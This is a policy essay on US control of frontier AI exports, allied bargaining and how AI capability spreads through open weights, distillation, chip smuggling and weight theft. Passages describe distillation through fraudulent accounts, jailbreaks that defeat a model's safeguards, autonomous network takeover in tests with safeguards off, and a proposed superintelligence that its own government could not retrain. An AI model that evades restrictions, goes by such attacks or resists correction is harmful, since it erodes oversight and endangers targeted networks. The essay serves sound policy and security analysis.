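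Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations, mainly in talks with Lutnick at the opening dinner, discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The plan would have offered a way around the ban, but the United States would have chosen the partners and could presumably have removed them.

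It was still an idea two weeks later, when Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that a scheme for only certain countries would add to fears of a gap between those with access and those without. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, argued that trusted partners should help set the standards rather than have something "imposed" on them.

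The EU was still negotiating with Anthropic on July 1. A European Commission spokesman told Axios that the Commission could meanwhile use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similar model from OpenAI. A second supplier helps if one company raises its prices or fails, but it gives much less protection against Washington, because both companies must obey the US government. OpenAI's next models, the GPT-5.6 family, went first to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. The Commerce Department also kept its power to withdraw access again.

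The Commission's spokesman added that the EU's own laws were "not up for negotiation". The Trump administration objects to European AI rules, so the EU had reason to fear that Washington might ask for looser rules in exchange for access. That would be a bad deal for the EU, because the access could disappear in an evening and passing a law again takes years.

Britain has had earlier access to new AI models than almost any other country, because its AI institute tests models that most governments cannot use. In September 2026, American officials asked that US agencies test new models before the British institute does. Britain would still get access under this arrangement, but only after the US government had decided whether to allow the models' release.

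### Pax Silica

The State Department runs a broader effort called Pax Silica, which brings together countries that supply chips, minerals, energy and other inputs for AI. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025, commits the signatories to cooperate on secure supply chains and protect sensitive technology. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. The declaration does not specify a number of chips, a price or a date. As with Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the wording is so loose that a partner that received nothing would struggle to prove a breach.

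News reports give different numbers of members, largely because Pax Silica has produced three separate documents.

| Document | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025, with later additions | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 |
| Statement on AI opportunity | June 25, 2026 | 35 |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 15, 2026 | 10 |

The first two totals come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The correct November total is ten states, including the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reproduces the State Department's list: the United States, Britain, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, names the same ten. Reports that give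 the number as nine count only America's partners.

The ten are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. They do not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC, two of the suppliers with the most leverage.

In June the signatories of the statement on AI opportunity agreed to regulate AI lightly, cooperate on chip supplies and expand access to computing power. They also agreed to "explore" exporting AI systems together, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The same day, the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that the EU had joined the original declaration, hoping for more secure chip supplies and new business. At the time, the ban still kept Europeans from using Anthropic's two newest models. Asked about the ban, a State Department representative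 quoted in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* saw no conflict between American dominance in technology and protecting that technology.

The San Francisco Declaration asks more of the partners. It sets out which technologies and infrastructure they should protect from theft, transfer or hostile control, calls for stricter enforcement of national rules, and proposes five working groups. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. The lack of binding obligations also protects the partners, because a country that sells chip machinery and gets nothing for signing can keep its machinery and change its policy without breaking a treaty.

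The United States has offered little money. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund and hoped that private and state investors would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. A second project would check and speed up cargo, beginning in Panama, with awards of up to $50 million each. Together, the two sums are less than a thousandth of what a year of aid on the Marshall Plan's scale would cost today.

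Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists the usual criticisms of the initiative, that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best available group, partly because Washington can tailor a separate deal to what each member supplies. But Bean found few tangible results by the summer, and warns that the effort will suffer if partners see no clear benefits. The fund's hoped-for investors include Singapore's Temasek and Mubadala, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, so partners' money would go into a project that the leader designed.

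Separate deals also favour the leader. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe bargains weakly because it has no common chip policy, even though it controls the bottleneck in chip-printing machines through ASML. It adds that a divided Europe suits American strategy.

Other critics object to the alliance itself. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the November signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. A data centre is one of the more durable benefits a leading power can offer a partner, but the people who live beside it may see it as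 harmful.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages for a particular country or region. Each package must include chips and data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and the government can then support the winners with loans, guarantees and other financing.

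The customer still pays for the package, so the only transfer is the value of the support. Suppose the government lends a partner $1 billion for ten years at 4 percent, when a commercial lender would charge 7 percent. The partner saves $30 million a year in interest, worth about $210 million today. It can keep that saving even if relations later worsen, unless the loan contract lets the lender demand early repayment.

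Each proposal must also state who will build, own and operate the data centres. Ownership affects how much the package is worth to the host country in a dispute, because a government that owns the chips can run any model it can obtain, while one that uses chips owned by an American cloud company has bought a service. The programme allows both arrangements, so a partner has to judge each package by its contract.

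### Chips for the Gulf

Since 2023 the United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced chips to the Gulf states, partly because it feared that the chips would reach China. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to press reports, up to 500,000 chips a year would go to the UAE, a fifth of them to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies with data centres there.

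The first licences were much smaller. By November 2025 Microsoft had installed chips in the UAE equal in power to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and it held licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. That month the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a state-owned Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. A licence limits how many chips a company can buy but does not show that any have arrived.

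Even a full delivery would not make either company a serious competitor. Leicht's plan for a coalition that could match the best American models assumed about 3 million advanced chips, and 35,000 is a little over 1 percent of that. The leader gave up almost none of its lead by selling these chips, but they would still be enough to run existing models for a government and many of its companies.

The power to switch the machines off depends on who owns them:

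- **Microsoft's chips** stay under Microsoft's control. The company can close the service, and an American order could oblige it to do so.
- **G42's and Humain's chips** have no remote switch, according to Nvidia, which said in 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switches". Washington could refuse licences for more chips, and it could stop American companies from supplying repairs, software updates and their best models. The machines would continue to run models whose weights the owner already had, including Chinese ones.

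The owner's position worsens over time, like that of a country that cannot make its own reactor fuel, but more slowly because chips last for several years. If a chip is useful for five years and a partner buys equal numbers every year, a ban on new sales removes about a fifth of its capacity in the first year and all of it after five. That would give the partner time to find another supplier or negotiate.

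The Gulf states bought the chips with their own money, and in March 2025 the UAE announced plans to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy Washington, which made it harder for the UAE to turn to China if the Americans disappointed it. In February 2026 the company announced a framework for meeting Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News. The United States mainly contributed permission. It had imposed the licence requirement itself, so part of the benefit was the easing of its own restriction, the tactic that Dennis and colleagues warn about. However, the restriction was not artificial, because the fear of leaks to China gave the United States a genuine reason for it.

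The American companies' machines in Abu Dhabi also work as a kind of deposit, much like those that Patell and Guest suggest, because the Emirati government could seize the buildings and the chips if Washington cut the UAE off. A single large site costs billions of dollars. But the operator might erase its models remotely first, leaving the UAE with the hardware but not the American models. The UAE would also hesitate to seize anything because it depends on the United States for much of its defence.

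### Demanding access in return for data centres and chips

Partners could ask for firmer terms. Davidson (2026), in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, starts from the fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will leave the United States with as much as 99 percent of world output. Davidson argues that democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, should help the United States beat China and, in return, insist on continued access to the best American AI on the same commercial terms as American companies.

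In several of the proposed bargains, a host country offers something it holds. A government could let AI companies build secure data centres on its soil in return for guaranteed access. Davidson thinks the companies would benefit too, because having machines abroad would give them more leverage over their own government. Countries could also invest heavily in AI companies in return for similar guarantees. Later, suppliers could refuse to keep selling chips to the United States unless it agreed to "kill switches" that let them disable or destroy American data centres if it withdrew access.

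The June order showed the weakness of company guarantees, because Anthropic could not keep serving its foreign customers once the government had forbidden it. A guarantee would have to come from the American government, or the host would need something it could seize or withhold. Supplying chips gives a partner better leverage than a single grant of land for data centres, because suppliers can stop deliveries in any month. That leverage lasts only until the United States has enough chips or can make its own, which is why Davidson wants the kill switches. Washington would have to accept the switches while it still needed the suppliers, and the suppliers would have to be sure that Washington could not secretly disable the switches.

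Davidson also argues that access alone might be enough for a long time, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, the owners of these other inputs will get much of the gain. A country that used cheap AI to build better factories would still have them if it lost access, though it might not run them as well. The argument weakens if one company pulls far ahead and can charge what it likes, as a leader close to dominance might, or if robots make existing factories and skills less valuable.

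The plan depends on a threat. Davidson argues that partners need a credible alternative to American AI, and that China is the only one. If the United States refuses access, they should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. One reader replied under the post that "encouraging middle powers to play both sides will just lead to chaos". The objection has force because these inputs decide the race. If the United States believed that Taiwan or the Netherlands might change sides, it would have a reason to act first by stockpiling, pressuring the supplier or racing harder. China would also have a reason to race harder, in the hope of getting the machines. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate directly.

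A partner with no alternative, however, can get almost nothing for its cooperation, as in the bargaining models. A country can keep some leverage at much lower risk by holding Chinese models with downloadable weights in reserve and buying services from both sides, without offering either side the other's supply of chips. That would not frighten Washington into quick concessions, but it would make a cut-off less damaging and therefore less useful as a threat.

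As a last resort, Davidson proposes that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to help the country crush others. This commitment would bind only if no American government could retrain or replace the system, which Davidson admits would mean a permanent transfer of military and political power to AI. Verifying the commitment would also be very hard. Another reader thought middle powers should demand a long ban on superintelligence instead.

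### Spreading the risk of a cut-off

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers are very unlikely to build frontier models, and that spending money on a weak national champion may postpone harder decisions until it is too late. Leicht thinks they should instead secure reliable access by importing AI commercially, under agreements between governments and the major developers, because ordinary accounts and APIs give customers few enforceable rights. Britain and the United States came closest to such an agreement with their Tech Prosperity Deal, which has since stalled.

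Leicht distinguishes three dangers, each with a different remedy:

| Danger | What the exporter does | Remedy | What the host holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Raises prices or supplies a weaker model | Software that works with several suppliers' models | The software, and the freedom to switch |
| Rationing | Moves scarce computing power to other uses | Suppliers in several places, some computing power at home | Its own data centres |
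| Cut-off | Ends access altogether | Secure computers for national security, a shared fallback model such as one from the French company Mistral | The computers, and the weights of the fallback model |

A country can store oil or uranium but, as Leicht points out, it cannot store AI services, only the chips and weights that produce them. Leicht admits that no country can entirely avoid the risk of a cut-off, since running its whole economy on domestic AI would ruin it in peacetime.

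A fallback can be worth having even if it is worse than the best models. Suppose American AI is worth 100 a year to a partner, and the partner's own fallback would provide 70. In a cut-off, the partner would then lose 30 instead of 100, so a leader that threatened one could demand concessions worth at most 30. If the partner faced such a threat one year in five, the fallback would save it 14 a year on average, which would exceed a maintenance cost of 10 a year. The saving shrinks as the best models improve and the fallback falls behind.

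Leicht expects firmer terms to benefit both sides, because importers would buy with less hesitation and could trust their main source of AI. Leicht also argues that a total cut-off would destroy the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The June order was narrower, covering two models for less than three weeks. Even so, more than 100 American and allied security experts signed a letter against it within a week, and the German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move its most sensitive data to its own systems. Such reactions harm the leader, but they restrain it only while it still needs customers.

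Leicht prefers the United States to China as a supplier but accepts that some countries will do well by playing the two against each other. Playing them off is less dangerous than Davidson's threat because the countries would be choosing where to buy AI rather than redirecting the equipment both powers depend on.

### What each host would still hold

The test of possession asks what a partner would have left if the leader changed its mind. Most of the offers fail it.

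| Offer | Who can stop it | What the partner would still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 accounts | Anthropic or the American government | Work it has already done with the model |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic or the American government | Repaired software |
| G7 "trusted partners" plan | The United States | Nothing, as a plan delivers nothing |
| Pax Silica | Any signatory, for its own part | Its own supplies and whatever a project has built |
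| Data centres that American companies own in the Gulf | The operator, at once | The land, and machines it would have to seize |
| Chips that G42 and Humain own | Nobody at a distance, though Washington can stop new sales | The chips, for several years |
| AI Exports Program package | Whoever owns the data centre and the model | Chips if it owns them, otherwise little |

The chips that G42 and Humain own clearly pass for as long as they last. So does any data centre that a partner owns under an export package and, to a small extent, the software that Glasswing partners repaired. American data centres in a host country pass only if the host is willing to seize them.

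Partners also paid the most for the chips. The owners bought them at market prices after making political concessions, so the leader was permitting a purchase and hardly making a payment. Access to Mythos through Glasswing came closer to a gift, but the leader could withdraw it. By December 2026, none of these deals had given a partner a large benefit that was both free and the partner's to keep.

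## How fast shared AI capability spreads

When a leader gives a partner AI that the partner can keep, the leader loses control over where it goes next. This proliferation has three drawbacks: the partner narrows the leader's lead, the technology may leak from the partner to third parties, and anyone who ends up with it may misuse it.

A leader can estimate how much lead time it would lose by asking how soon the partner would have gained the same ability anyway. For leakage, it can multiply the chance that a third party gets the technology by the months of work this would save that party. Misuse is the hardest to quantify, but testers can measure what a model does with its safeguards off, and security agencies can count the attacks that follow a release. All three estimates depend on how far the rest of the world trails the leader. For example, third parties have no need to steal the technology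 if they can already download an equivalent.

### How far followers trail

The usual measure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models of different ages on one scale. Raschka took the best open model's score and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it.

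On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to their in-house models is probably longer.

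The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) made a similar comparison for Epoch AI, using an index of cybersecurity ability alone. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier version, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short hacking tasks, the model matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer tests of that kind. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to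 ten months.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so public tests probably understate the gap.

### What a short gap does to the price

If the leader gives a partner the weights of one of its own models, the partner gains only the model's lead over open models, which it could have downloaded for free. That lead is the number of months by which open models trail the leader, minus the model's age.

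| Age of the model handed over | Partner's head start if open models trail by 3 months | Partner's head start if they trail by 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Just released | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| 2 months | 1 month | 4.5 months |
| 4 months | None | 2.5 months |
| 7 months | None | None |

When the gap is short, the leader gives up only a few months of its lead over the partner, but the gift is also worth less to the partner. With a three-month gap, the partner could download an equally good model three months after receiving the newest one. A partner with a 6.5-month gap starts further ahead of the free models and stays ahead of them for longer. If the gift's value is proportional to both the size and the duration of that advantage, it is worth almost five times as much as with a three-month gap, since (6.5 ÷ 3)² is about 4.7. Free models may also be cheaper to run. In the network test,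 AISI estimated that a run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it resembled.

A transfer that does the leader little harm is therefore not necessarily a good deal. It creates value only if a month of progress benefits the partner more than sharing it harms the leader. Between two rivals in a race, the benefit and the harm may be nearly equal, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Sharing with a country that was never going to race doesn't shrink the leader's lead, so the leader needs to worry only about leakage and misuse.

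Followers have also stayed within months of the leaders without any agreement. Raschka finds that several leading open models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, and Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Without having to promise anything, followers thus already get something like the old discoveries that a leader hands over in Stafford and Trager's constant-gap deal, so a leader has only its newest few months of progress to offer.

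This could change if the leading companies stopped releasing their best models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht separates followers that do all the work independently, and spend nearly as much as the leader, from followers that depend on seeing and imitating what the leader has released. The second group would fall further behind without new releases. A gift of technology would then be worth much more, and the leader would give up more by making it.

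Leicht also doubts that a four-month-old model would help a country that mainly fears the leader will use its newest AI to speed up the next round of research. If that happened, a four-month delay could become a permanent disadvantage.

### Copying, smuggling and theft

Capability can spread even through access that the leader monitors. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but competitors can distill them too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's regional restrictions were supposed to block these companies from using Claude.

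In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six China-based firms of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from four American model families since late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies called this the core of the firms' strategy and said it significantly shortened their development times.

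The scale of distillation is well documented, but nobody has published a measure of how much it has shortened followers' lag behind the leading companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic and the American government also have an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying. One way to measure the effect would be to compare a follower's rate of progress before and after a leading company shuts the follower's accounts.

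Chips leak differently, because each one can be in only one place. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a single network that it said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling on this scale has not removed the American lead in hardware. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

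Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a leader can't detect theft by checking whether anything is missing, and a single copy is enough to spread them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. The French company Mistral said in early 2024 that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Anthropic strengthened its protection against weight theft in May 2025, but it excluded insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it aimed to stop. Weights held by a partner government would be harder to protect than weights held in a company's own offices, because the leader would not run the computers or hire the staff.

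AISI explains that once a model's weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban abusers or withdraw it. Running AI that capable doesn't require a large data centre for long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within about a year.

The risk grows with the number of partners and with the gap. Suppose ten partners hold the newest model's weights, and each has a 1 percent chance per month of losing control of them.

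| | Equal open model arrives after 3 months | Equal open model arrives after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak before then | 26 percent | 45 percent |
| Average head start for outsiders | 0.4 months | 1.5 months |

The averages include cases in which nothing leaks. Doubling the gap more than triples the average head start, because a leak becomes more likely and saves outsiders more time when it happens. The 1 percent figure is invented, and a leader would have to estimate the real one from each partner's security.

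### What a misused model could do

AISI's hardest hacking test was a simulated company network named Zero Energy. AISI staff spent five months building the network with strong security and did not plant a weakness for the models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

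Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with either model. It is more relevant to a transfer of weights, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. A leader should judge an offer of access by tests with the safeguards on, and an offer of weights by tests with them off.

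In April 2026 the best closed model had only just taken over a small, weakly defended network in AISI's tests. The advance from there to Zero Energy took about as long as the gap Lee and Barry measured, so a follower six or seven months behind may be a whole class of target behind. If that gap holds, an open model able to beat Zero Energy would appear by about mid-2027. AISI warns, however, that past gaps do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

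The damage so far has been smaller than some people feared. GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and found that the same attempts failed against Claude. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had come out with open weights in April.

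A wave of serious software flaws came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument, but he is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word and expects an expensive period of turbulence. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. The record of attacks so far is reassuring, but it covers only a few weeks, and the most successful intruders may not have been noticed.

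The relevant measure for a leader is how much harm sharing a model would add. Giving a partner the weights of a model that matches GLM-5.3 would now add almost nothing to what criminals can do, because they can already download GLM-5.3, but sharing the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra could bring forward a much more serious kind of attack by half a year.

### Which transfers spread most

The table runs from the transfers that spread least to those that spread most.

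| Transfer | What can spread beyond the partner | What the leader can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products, such as medicines | The product and perhaps its formula | Future supplies |
| Narrow defensive tools | The tool, and clues about the weaknesses it repairs | Updates |
| Monitored access | Answers that others can use to train their own models | Access, but no answers already copied |
| Chips abroad | The chips, through resale or smuggling | Future sales, repairs and software updates |
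| Model weights | Everything the model can do, in unlimited copies | Nothing except newer versions |

A leader could reasonably give partners chips in place of model access, or access in place of chips. A smuggled chip is lost to its first owner and becomes outdated within years, while answers copied from a model can help train any number of others. But a chip can run any model its owner can get, including one trained on copied answers, so transferring chips and leaking capability through access each make the other more harmful.

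The order is almost the reverse of what a partner would choose, because a partner wants things the leader cannot take back. Finished products are the main exception. If AI helps a company design a malaria drug, the leader can ship the drug without sharing the model. Another manufacturer might copy the formula, which would hurt the company's profits but not help anyone build AI or break into a network. The leader could not undo the health benefits to people who had taken the drug, but it could cut off the supply, so the partner would want a large stock or the right and the means to make the drug itself.

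However, medicines don't change the partner's position in the race, so a deal that relies on them could break down in the same way as one that relies on regular cash payments.

### Older and defensive technology

Shared technology holds a bargain together by keeping the partner able to race, but that ability also makes a race more dangerous if the bargain breaks down. The leader can't remove this danger without also removing the partner's threat to race.

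A leader could try to limit the danger by sharing only old technology. But a general-purpose model more than three months old, or six or seven months old in cybersecurity, probably has a free equivalent, so sharing it would be harmless but of no value to the partner. Sharing a newer model would give the partner capabilities before they are free, but would bring the danger forward by the same number of months. A leader could still make an old model useful by supplying the chips, electricity and engineers to run it, but then most of the benefit would come from the chips and engineers.

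Old technology makes a better transfer in fields where followers are years behind and the technology does not help anyone build AI. A leader might have designs for crops, batteries or medicines that no one else would develop for a decade. These would be valuable to a partner, although they would not help it keep up in AI.

A stronger version of the reply is that the leader can share defences. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave chosen organisations early use of Mythos, is a partial test. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during a head start of about five months, before an open model with similar abilities arrived. In June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were already so close that the dispute over restricting Mythos no longer mattered. That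 was premature, since CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity on its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Even a short gap gave defenders useful time, and their repairs remain useful after it closes. The leader provided this benefit without handing over any weights.

Defensive information can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A partner that receives fixes early is safer only if it installs them quickly, and if a leader sends them to twenty governments at once, they might leak from any of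 the twenty before everyone has installed them.

Shared defences may protect a partner less well against the leader that supplies them than against other dangers. Patell and Guest use "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush its adversaries later, even if it wants to. Giving a rival defences that even a dominant leader could not break would be such a guarantee. The rival would have less to fear from losing the race, so it would accept a smaller payment to stay out. But software defences may not stay strong for long enough. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer than it did. The rival would need new defences every few months from the country they were meant to stop, and it would suspect that the leader had left itself a way in.

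An ally or supplier worries more about criminals and hostile states than about the leader, and shares the leader's interest in stopping those threats. It can accept defensive tools with less suspicion than a rival would, and regular updates protect it even though the leader could end them. Defensive technology therefore suits partners the leader already trusts. It offers much less to a rival, whose threat to race makes the leader willing to share benefits.
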